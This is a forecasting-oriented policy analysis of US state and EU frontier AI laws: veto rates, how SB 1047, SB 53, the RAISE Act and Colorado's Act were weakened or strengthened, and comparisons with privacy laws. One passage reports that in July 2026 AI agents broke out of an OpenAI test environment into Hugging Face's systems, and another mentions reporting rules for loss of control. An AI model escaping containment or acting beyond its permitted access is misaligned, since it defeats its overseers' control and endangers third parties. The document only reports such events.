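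Unlike New York's chapter amendments, the recommendations are public from the start, and the legislature must vote again before the bill can become law. The forecast question "Will Pritzker veto this bill?" is therefore ambiguous, because he could return the bill with changes and it could still become law a few months later.

### AI bills that industry opposed

Most of the bills behind these rates had no powerful opponent, but frontier AI bills usually have one. AI and automation bills that reached a governor despite organized industry opposition are therefore a closer reference class. The table lists nine prominent cases.

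| Bill | Year | Main effect | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | 2023 | Require a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 2024 | Make developers and users of "high-risk" AI guard against discrimination | Signed |
| California AB 2286 | 2024 | Require a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Impose safety duties on developers of the most expensive models | Vetoed |
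| Virginia HB 2094 | 2025 | Regulate "high-risk" AI, much as in Colorado | Vetoed |
| California SB 7 | 2025 | Limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers | Vetoed |
| California AB 1064 | 2025 | Restrict companion chatbots for children | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Require published safety frameworks | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed, with agreed changes |

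Governors vetoed six of the nine bills, or 67%, more than four times Newsom's overall rate of 14%. With so few cases, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 88%. Even the low end is well above Newsom's rate, so industry opposition very probably raises the chance of a veto.

The cases are also not independent. AB 2286 was essentially a repeat of AB 316, and Newsom decided six of the nine bills, vetoing five. Of the other three, Virginia's Glenn Youngkin, a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, vetoed one, and the Democratic governors of Colorado and New York signed the other two. Much of the 67% veto rate may therefore reflect one governor who is about to leave office, so the table is weak evidence about how Hochul, Pritzker or Newsom's successor will act.

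Selection also distorts the figure. High-profile vetoes are easier to remember than bills signed with little publicity, so a list of prominent cases probably contains too many vetoes. A systematic search through the opponents named in committee analyses would find more signed bills. Which bills to count is also debatable. Newsom vetoed SB 1220 in 2024, which CalMatters describes as a ban on replacing workers in agencies' call centers with AI, but that dispute mainly concerned the state's own workforce. He also vetoed SB 11, an AI bill that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026) lists with SB 7 among the vetoed bills.

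The table is also biased because it misses vetoes that legislators avoided. When a governor's staff signal that a bill is unacceptable, its author may withdraw it, so that it never enters the table, or soften it and win a signature. SB 53 lost its requirement for outside evaluators before it reached Newsom, and he signed a milder chatbot bill, SB 243, on the day he vetoed AB 1064. The 67% therefore applies only to bills that are still contested in their final form. A newly introduced bill that the governor opposes is more likely to be weakened than vetoed.

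### The argument over SB 1047

In September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, a participant in an online debate about whether he would veto it asked why so many people put the chance at about 50% when the base rate was about 15%. The participant accepted that the rate might be higher for controversial bills but did not think SB 1047 had been very controversial among California's politicians, since both chambers had passed it.

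Others estimated 60% and 80%, arguing that SB 1047 was too unusual for the typical veto rate to apply. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had publicly opposed it, and one participant believed she had never before opposed a state bill by a California Democrat. Another pointed to seven Democratic votes against the bill and to the many members who had not voted, which can be a polite way of voting no.

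The skeptic then asked why legislators would defy Pelosi and the large technology companies if Newsom would not. The reply was that a single legislator attracts little attention, but everyone would hold Newsom personally responsible for signing. Many people also thought he wanted to be president, for which he would need the support of donors and national party leaders.

Both sides could have checked their numbers with arithmetic. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 typical bills, Newsom vetoes 150 and signs 850, and 30 of the signed bills faced opposition as strong as SB 1047's. For such opposition to imply a 60% chance of a veto, 45 of the vetoed bills must have faced it too (45 out of 75). For 80%, the number rises to 120, which is hard to believe when budget concerns alone explain about 30% of vetoes. But if only 10 signed bills had faced such opposition, 40 vetoed ones would be enough for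 80%. The estimates therefore depended mainly on how often Newsom signed bills despite that much opposition, and none of the participants offered a figure.

The table above would have been little help at the time. Before that September it contained only two decided cases, AB 316, which Newsom vetoed, and Colorado's law, which Governor Jared Polis signed. That is a veto rate of 50%, but with almost no confidence. Newsom then vetoed AB 2286 days before SB 1047, which raised the rate to two in three. A forecaster who used a class of controversial bills would therefore have given an estimate between the skeptic's 15% and the highest estimate, close to what many people were already saying.

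Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. The 80% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.04 and the 60% forecast 0.16, while a 15% forecast would have earned 0.72. One result can't show which method was better, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. But later cases support the forecasters who departed from the general veto rate, as Newsom vetoed two of the three contested AI bills he decided in 2025.

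The argument that presidential ambition drives Newsom's decisions has held up less well. In 2026 he was still widely expected to run for president, yet CalMatters reports that he gave special attention to AI guardrails that year and signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI. One of them makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm. In the same month he rejected pension, work-from-home and environmental bills. Walters (2026), in *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, read those vetoes as a move to the right that angered some unions. Presidential ambition is not much use for predicting Newsom's decisions if it can explain both his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of tougher rules on technology companies.

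### The veto message as a guide to the next bill

Governors usually explain a veto in writing, and legislators use the explanation to draft a new version of the bill. Micheli told CalMatters that legislators mostly try to address the governor's concerns, and that politics decides only a small number of bills. SB 1047 was plausibly one of them.

Newsom's two main objections were that the bill covered only the largest models and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Read literally, these objections pointed to a law that would regulate particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe or for Congress before acting, and he announced that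 outside experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help develop safeguards.

Some readers accepted the objections as sincere. One critic of the veto thought the complaint about model size was a pretext, but still expected California to turn to rules on particular uses, like those in the EU's AI Act. The critic also predicted that no later bill would be as light as SB 1047. SB 53 proved both expectations wrong a year later.

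The expert group published its report in June 2025 and recommended transparency about frontier models. Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow it, and Newsom signed the bill. A forecaster would have come closer to that bill by asking what process Newsom had committed to in his veto message, and who would run it, than by studying his objections.

Newsom's later vetoes also undercut his objections to SB 1047. He vetoed SB 7, which dealt with the kind of critical decision he had said SB 1047 failed to address, and AB 1064, which targeted a specific use of AI by a vulnerable group.

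A vetoed proposal can still become law, and whether it does seems to depend on whether the author rewrites the bill. Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill on the middlemen who negotiate drug prices in 2024 and signed a reworked version in 2025, as he did with frontier AI. He vetoed the driverless-truck bill a second time after it came back nearly unchanged. In New York, Hochul has rejected the Grieving Families Act four years in a row, according to New York Focus.

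## Comparing texts: how frontier AI laws were weakened, delayed and strengthened

A veto count treats SB 53 and the RAISE Act as simple successes, because governors signed both. It leaves out how much each bill lost or gained on the way. Dilution is harder to count than vetoes because it happens in the wording of successive drafts, but a forecaster can measure it by following a fixed checklist of provisions from version to version. Seven items cover most of what companies and legislators fought over:

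- Who is covered: which models and companies have duties.
- Limits on release: any rule that can stop a company from deploying a model.
- Outside audits: whether someone independent must check the company's compliance.
- Liability: what a court can order besides a fine, such as damages or an order to stop.
- Fines: the maximum penalty and what triggers it.
- Reporting deadline: how soon a company must report an incident.
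- Start date: when the duties begin.

A revision weakens an item if a company could do less and still comply, or would risk less by not complying. It strengthens the item if the reverse is true. Each revision is compared with the version just before it, and each item counts once per revision.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions of SB 1047 between May and late August 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the version legislators considered that spring already put duties on AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power, and created a state body to oversee them.

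Some early changes made the bill tougher. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) presented amendments meant to strengthen it, including one that removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most duties by concluding in advance that a model would not have dangerous capabilities.

The largest round of changes came in August, just before the final votes. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group that co-sponsored the bill. By the rule above, 11 of the overview's 19 entries loosened the bill, five tightened it and three had no clear direction.

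Several changes loosened the bill. Fines now applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" as the earlier text required. A company that spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune someone else's model had no duties under the bill. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

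The changes that tightened the bill mostly concerned openness and audits. Developers had to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the regulator. Auditors became subject to binding state rules and faced fines for knowing misrepresentations. On the checklist, the August round weakened four items (coverage, limits on release, liability and fines), strengthened one (audits) and left two unchanged.

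Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the most visible source of pressure to amend the bill. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments dealt with the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Earlier amendments had responded to concerns from developers of open-source models. After the later amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement (Fortune, 2024).

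Other opponents were not persuaded. The newsletter From the New World argued that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only", since a Board of Frontier Models remained. This was partly right. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept a nine-member board that had to approve the state's regulations, but it required companies to send their compliance statements to the attorney general. The concessions won over one important company but did not prevent the veto.

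A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which was weaker than the vetoed bill on six of the seven items.

| Item | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 as signed (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train; operators of large computing clusters | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
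| Limits on release | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm; ability to shut a model down | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; large companies must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | Damages, punitive damages and court orders | Fines only, apart from whistleblower cases |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
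| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Start date | Audits and main fines from January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |

Fines are the hardest item to score as weaker or stronger. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the minimum SB 1047 would have covered, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But California could have collected it only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53, the supposedly weaker law, lets the attorney general fine a large company for failing to publish its framework, even if its model has harmed nobody.

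SB 53 was much stricter when signed than when introduced, but weaker than its July 2025 version, which still required developers to hire an outside evaluator. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying and reports that legislators gave up both liability and safety provisions.

### New York: the RAISE Act before the governor's changes

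Legislators had already removed a good deal from the RAISE Act before it reached Governor Hochul, who gets much of the credit, or blame, for softening it. The comparison below uses the bill as introduced in March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the version that both chambers passed that June, and the chapter amendment (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

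| Item | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | After chapter amendment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Same, but counting only final training runs | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Limits on release | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Same | None, but large developers must register |
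| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Liability | Court orders; affiliated companies can share liability | Court orders | Fines only |
| Maximum fine | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | Same | January 1, 2027 |

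Between March and June, the bill lost its yearly audit requirement, its protections for employees who report dangers, and a rule that would have let courts reach the assets of affiliated companies set up to avoid liability. The governor never received a version with the audit requirement. CSIS correctly notes that the requirement "faced fierce opposition" and was absent from the signed text, but this could give the impression that she removed it.

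A less obvious change narrowed who was covered, although the threshold stayed at $100 million. The March text counted all the compute used to train a model toward that threshold. The June text, in the New York State Senate's later print of the bill, counted only the final training run, which excluded earlier experiments and failed attempts. A company could therefore spend well over $100 million on training and remain outside the law.

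The switch from percentages to fixed fines in the June text raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training their frontier models and lowered it for those that had spent more. At $200 million, the March bill's maximums of 5% and 15% equal the June text's $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $1 billion in training costs, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million in the March bill to $10 million in June, and then to $1 million in the final law.

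Between introduction and passage, then, three items became weaker (coverage, audits and liability), three did not change, and fines moved in both directions.

### A chapter amendment in practice

For three months after Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, the enacted law differed from the one everyone expected to apply. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned readers that it described amendments legislators had promised to approve, and that the statute "as literally enacted" still used the old compute-cost thresholds.

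Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the amendment's introduction to January 6. Hochul signed it on March 27, 98 days after signing the original. The June text was to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, which was March 19. On a literal reading, the stricter version was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the start to 2027.

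Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million fine. The final scale of $1 million and $3 million suggests that the bill's sponsors won a small concession. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of those sponsors, introduced the amendment. His office's announcement at signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), presented the law as a victory despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

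The chapter amendment weakened five items on the checklist: coverage, limits on release, liability, fines and the start date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* singles out the change in coverage, because the revenue test reduces the number of companies with the heavier duties. A laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training but sells little no longer has to write a safety framework. But any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now has basic duties, whatever it spent.

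The amendment also made the law stricter in several ways, though the checklist counts only one of them, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Large developers must now report on the risks from their internal use of models, register with the state and pay a share of the cost of oversight. The new office that administers the law can write regulations and add reporting requirements without new legislation. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 to just over 50.

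The checklist does not show that the amendment greatly reduced what companies have to report, even though it shortened the deadlines. Under the June text, companies had to report theft of a model's weights, a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of their controls if the incident gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final text, they have to report theft of weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury.

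In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal test environment at OpenAI and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. The June text would very probably have covered such an event. Under the final text, a company could argue that nobody was hurt and the agents had not deceived it, so it had nothing to report and the 24-hour deadline did not apply.

The final law isn't necessarily worse. Hochul's complaint that the June text was too vague has some merit. That text required companies to implement "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and left courts to decide what those terms meant. The final text holds companies to their own published frameworks instead. AEI argues more generally that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The checklist measures how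 much a law requires, but a law that requires less may be easier to enforce.

### Colorado: delay, then replacement

Colorado's AI Act, signed in 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and it aimed to prevent discrimination. Although it is not a frontier law, it is a useful comparison because it is older than the frontier laws and has already gone through a full cycle of revision.

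CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports that legislators, under pressure from the technology industry, narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. In an August 2025 special session, the legislature delayed the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the Act, convened a working group in October 2025 to reconsider it. Its members came from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital. In March 2026 they unanimously proposed repealing and replacing the Act. Their draft dropped the duty to assess a system's risks in advance. It focused on telling people when software had influenced a decision about them, and gave them the right to correct the data and ask for a human review.

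The draft also covered fewer decisions. The original Act applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, while the draft required that AI "materially influences" the outcome, which CAID considers a narrower test. The draft no longer covered legal services, and it would give companies 90 days to fix a violation before any penalty.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main author of the Act, then introduced the bill that repealed it. LexBlog (2026) described the bill as removing many of the Act's key features "in favor of a disclosure-based regime". The legislature passed it in May, so the original Act's main duties never applied to any company.

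In all three American cases, the original sponsor put forward the text that weakened the law. Wiener amended SB 1047, Gounardes introduced New York's chapter amendment and Rodriguez filed Colorado's replacement. A forecaster who watches only a bill's opponents will tend to hear about changes late, because the sponsor usually decides what to give up. The sponsor's public statements about "reasonable amendments" are an earlier signal.

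### The European Union: which duties moved

Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported at the end of April that negotiators had just reached political agreement on the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Most of the Act's provisions were due to apply on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission, which drafted the AI Act and enforces part of it, proposed the package in November 2025. It mainly proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, saying that the technical standards companies needed were late. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028.

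The proposal did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, the EU's counterpart to the American frontier laws. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on August 2, 2026, as planned. The questions "Will the EU delay the AI Act?" and "Will the EU delay the AI Act's rules for frontier models?" would therefore have had opposite answers.

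Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules both put duties on thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, and both ran into trouble as their start dates approached. The frontier laws bind a few companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks. This is a reason to expect fewer delays for frontier laws than the Colorado case alone would suggest, though New York postponed its start date by nine months.

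### Counting the changes

The table shows each revision's score on the seven items. It leaves out the step from SB 1047 to SB 53, because those were separate bills, and it leaves out proposals that have not become law.

| Revision | Before or after signing | Weaker | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Before (later vetoed) | 4 | 1 |
| SB 53, audit duty added and then removed | Before | 1 | 1 |
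| RAISE Act, March to June 2025 | Before | 3 | 0 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Before | 1 | 0 |
| RAISE Act, chapter amendment | After | 5 | 1 |
| Colorado AI Act, delay and replacement | After | 2 | 0 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | After | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 3 |

Of the 20 changes with a clear direction, 17 weakened the law and three made it stricter. Before signing, nine changes weakened the law and two made it stricter; after signing, eight weakened it and one made it stricter. This split is less certain than the totals because the RAISE Act's chapter amendment, counted here as a change after signing, could just as well count as one before it. There would then be 14 weaker and three stricter changes before signing, and three weaker and none stricter after it.

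The total of 17 to 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because changes within one revision come from one negotiation and so the 20 changes are not independent. Counting by case is safer, and all four cases moved toward weaker law overall. If laws were equally likely to become weaker or stricter, all four would become weaker about one time in 16. That is suggestive, but the true share of laws that become weaker could still be far below 100%. Even if it were only 47%, all four would become weaker about 5% of the time.

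The choice of cases biases the result in the same direction. Colorado's Act and the EU package attract attention because governments changed them, while few people write about laws that stayed the same. The New York and California cases are also linked, since New York's amendment deliberately copied California's text.

Scoring also involves judgment. For example, CAID describes Colorado's special-session law as a new set of transparency duties in one passage and as the measure that delayed the Act in another. The delay fits the later events, but a coder who relied on the first passage would have recorded a stricter law. Two people should score the texts separately and compare results before anyone relies on a difference of one or two items.

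The four cases are more informative about which provisions survive. Versions of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act included outside audits, but no audit requirement became law in California or New York. Illinois later enacted one, so audits survived in one case of four. Bans on releasing dangerous models passed both chambers in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but neither ban lasted. Incident reporting survived every revision, and New York's 72-hour deadline never changed. Forecasters who expect a frontier bill to pass should therefore give each provision its own odds, low for audits and release bans and high for reporting.

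### Do incidents make the laws stricter?

These histories suggest a cycle in which legislators weaken a safety law to get it enacted and then strengthen it after something goes wrong. The weakening is well documented, but the evidence for strengthening is recent and consists mostly of proposals.

Much of that evidence dates from after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. By July 23, members of the US House had unveiled a bill that would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called recent behavior by AI agents a "warning shot" (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*).

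Governor Hochul also changed her position. Her chapter amendment had removed the ban on unsafe releases, but in September she said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. She also planned to explore ways to build on the RAISE Act in the following months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

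CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, concluded that the kill switch had lost support after SB 1047, because none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. That was accurate at the time, but within a month the idea was back in Congress, and within three months a governor had endorsed the possibility of one.

The most detailed proposal is the bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, S10731, which Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions, which would make the law stricter on at least five of the seven items:

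- Coverage would extend to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, which would bring in rich companies with no products on sale.
- The state's AI office could limit the computing that a developer uses for training or automated research, when that is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
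- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the deployment of a model in New York.
- Companies would report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, and would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated.

Several of these would restore, in a stronger form, provisions that the original bill lost in 2025. The spending test would close a gap that the chapter amendment opened, and the examiners would revive the audit duty from March 2025. No earlier version of the RAISE Act had anything like the limit on computing.

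Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that the July incident had exposed how little outsiders can check. The outside researchers who investigated it had only a few days and limited access to company information. Snyder also cited growing public awareness of AI risks, including a widely read series of posts by a former Anthropic employee, and the lack of a federal policy as reasons for the bill, so it can't be attributed to the incident alone.

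New York has also tightened its oversight without amending the RAISE Act. In November, Shanklin (2026) reported in *New York will independently test AI models* that a state research center would test AI models itself instead of relying on companies' own accounts. This counts as no change on the checklist because the text of the act is the same, so forecasters who define strengthening as an amendment will miss it.

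Other evidence fits the cycle badly because it shows that laws can become stricter without an accident. Illinois legislators approved their audit rule before the July incident. SB 53 was expanded in the summer of 2025 because of an expert report, and the Assembly committee strengthened SB 1047 as part of the normal legislative process.

Alarming events can also lead to a weaker response than people expect. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS recounts that the White House then considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order it issued in June made this voluntary. The federal position later hardened. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told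 frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and that the three most serious frontier bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. A forecaster would therefore have recorded a weak federal response in June but a strong one in December.

In a September statement, the sponsors first asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace of development, with outside verification, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments. They added that such an agreement was no substitute for government action, and Gounardes introduced his bill eight weeks later.

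By early December 2026 no state had enacted a stricter frontier law in response to the July incident. This is weak evidence about whether one will, because New York's legislature had finished its regular work for the year before the incident. S10731 died when the session closed, so its sponsors must introduce it again in 2027. Hochul made her September remarks weeks before an election in which she was contrasting herself with President Trump on AI safety, so her position after the election will be better evidence of what she would sign.

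The first sign of RAISE Act 2.0's fate will probably come from its sponsors. The original RAISE Act lost its audit duty within three months of introduction, while it was still in the legislature. If the new bill still includes licensed examiners when the first chamber votes, it will already have done better than the original.

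## Historical comparison: privacy laws

The frontier AI laws are too recent to show what happens to a new kind of state technology law over ten or twenty years, but three older privacy laws offer some evidence. California passed the first law on data breaches in 2002 and the first broad law on consumer data in 2018. Illinois passed a strict law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2008. Every other state later passed a breach law, and at least 20 others passed a broad consumer data law, but only two passed a biometric law similar to Illinois's.

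### Breach notification

California's SB 1386, passed in 2002 and in effect since 2003, requires organizations to tell people when someone has stolen their unencrypted personal data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States and Territories* (2022) calls it the first such law in the world.

No other state copied California's breach notification law for more than two years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people. The company at first notified only Californians, because no other state required it to notify anyone. Officials elsewhere demanded that their residents be notified too. Hamilton (2025) counts 32 states that passed breach laws in 2005 and 2006.

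| Period | States adopting | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 1 |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 1 |
| 2005–2006 | 33 | 34 |
| 2007–2008 | 10 | 44 |
| 2009–2010 | 2 | 46 |
| 2011–2016 | 1 | 47 |
| 2017–2018 | 3 | 50 |

These figures follow Hamilton's dates except for Florida. Hamilton lists 2014, when Florida rewrote its law, but the state passed its first one in 2005. The second and tenth adopters both passed their laws in 2005, three years after California, and the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018.

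Most states adopted a weaker version of California's breach notification law. California requires notice whenever an unauthorized person acquires the data. Thirty of the other 49 states (61%) excuse a company from notifying people if the breach is unlikely to harm them, according to the table of state laws in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023). This exception does not necessarily make a law worse. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates that laws without it raised reports of identity theft by about 5%.

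The laws became stricter over time. Hamilton found that 35 of the 50 states had amended the content of their laws by 2018. Seventeen states now set a specific deadline for notifying people, and 12 of them added it by amendment. States that passed their laws later also tended to start with broader ones. Three of the six that passed laws after 2008 covered health data from the beginning, compared with one of the first 44.

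Hamilton estimates that privacy laws had about 23% more strict clauses for each year later that states adopted them. That figure is too precise for the evidence, because the analysis counts only three kinds of clause, only ten states had any of them at the start, and one of those ten, Florida, is misdated. Still, later laws clearly tended to be stricter, the opposite of the weakening that the early frontier laws went through.

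All fifty states passed data breach laws without waiting for proof that they worked. In studies published after the last state had acted, Kesari found that requiring companies to notify state regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10%, while Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant change in the number or size of breaches. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that other states will wait for proof that California's frontier law prevents accidents before passing their own.

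### Consumer privacy

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, including the right to see it, delete it and stop its sale. It began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when legislators agreed to pass a similar bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copycat CCPA Bills Introduced in States Across Country*, legislators passed the bill within a week, with little debate.

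The legislature began amending the act almost at once. Changes in September 2018 delayed enforcement, and bills in 2019 clarified definitions and exempted most employee data for a year. The first major change came in November 2020, a little over two years after the act passed, when voters approved a ballot measure that made the law stricter, added new rights and created a state privacy agency.

Other states acted more slowly on privacy than they had on breaches. The second state passed its law almost three years after California, and the tenth did so after five. *US State Privacy Laws Overview*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists two new laws in 2021 (Virginia and Colorado), two in 2022, seven in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025. Oklahoma and Alabama followed in spring 2026, bringing the total to 21, including California. The count may be higher, since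 the technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported in November that four states had enacted privacy legislation that year.

#### Which text spread

At first, legislators in other states copied California's privacy law. Davis Wright Tremaine examined early bills in nine states and found that six followed the full California model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Trends* describes dozens of nearly identical bills. None of these copies became law.

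The text that spread to other states came from Washington State, which never enacted it. Legislators there introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019 and in several later years, but could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue companies. Virginia passed a version in March 2021. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) reports that 18 of the 19 state laws then in existence followed the Washington framework, with California's the only exception. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Alabama and Oklahoma Introduce Virginia-Style Privacy Laws* places both 2026 laws in the same group. All 20 later adopters therefore used the Washington framework rather than California's text.

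Francis gives two possible reasons why states copied the Washington framework instead of California's law. The first is that California's law kept changing, through a ballot initiative, a bill, a second ballot measure and several rounds of regulations, which made it hard to copy. The second is that technology lobbyists promoted the Washington framework in a coordinated campaign. They had reason to prefer at least Virginia's version of it. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia, Not California, Is Privacy's Next Top Model* (2021) noted that Virginia's act was only eight pages long and a better fit for business.

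"Virginia's lighter version" fits some of these laws but not all. Virginia's act was stricter than California's on one point, requiring companies to get consent before using sensitive data such as health information or precise location. Colorado and Connecticut then adopted the same framework with stronger protections, some taken from California.

A requirement to honor universal opt-outs separates the lighter state privacy laws from the others fairly well. A universal opt-out lets people refuse the sale of their data everywhere at once, for example through a browser setting, instead of company by company. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), from a think tank that wants a single federal law without this requirement, finds it in 12 of the 21 state laws, including California's. Nine of the 20 later adopters (45%), including Virginia, left it out. The privacy advocates at EPIC gave a similar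 share of laws failing grades. EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) reports that eight of the first 19 laws failed and none earned an A.

#### Later amendments

As with breach laws, states have mostly tightened their privacy laws after passing them. Nine of the 19 states amended theirs in 2025 alone. Francis describes the changes in several of them. The first substantial tightening came one year after enactment in Connecticut, two years after in Montana and Oregon, and three years after in Colorado and Virginia. These states are not a random sample, because a survey of amendments gives little information about laws that stayed the same. But the pattern suggests that legislators often add to a light first law.

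Passage in one chamber did not settle whether a state privacy bill would become law or what it would require. Earlier versions of Oklahoma's bill passed the state House several times over seven years before one became law, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation*. In June 2026, the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a stricter bill that would let individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate passed its own version, and in *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts accused large technology companies of "lobbying furiously" to weaken the final text.

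### Biometric privacy

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprints, face geometry or similar data. Its enforcement clause is unusually strong because anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

Texas and Washington also adopted biometric privacy laws, but unlike Illinois's, theirs don't let individuals sue. The Texas law, which took effect in its current form in 2009, lets only the state attorney general sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Washington's 2017 law also relies on the attorney general, and it excludes data taken from photographs and recordings. In the 18 years since Illinois passed its law, no other state has enacted a stand-alone law as strong.

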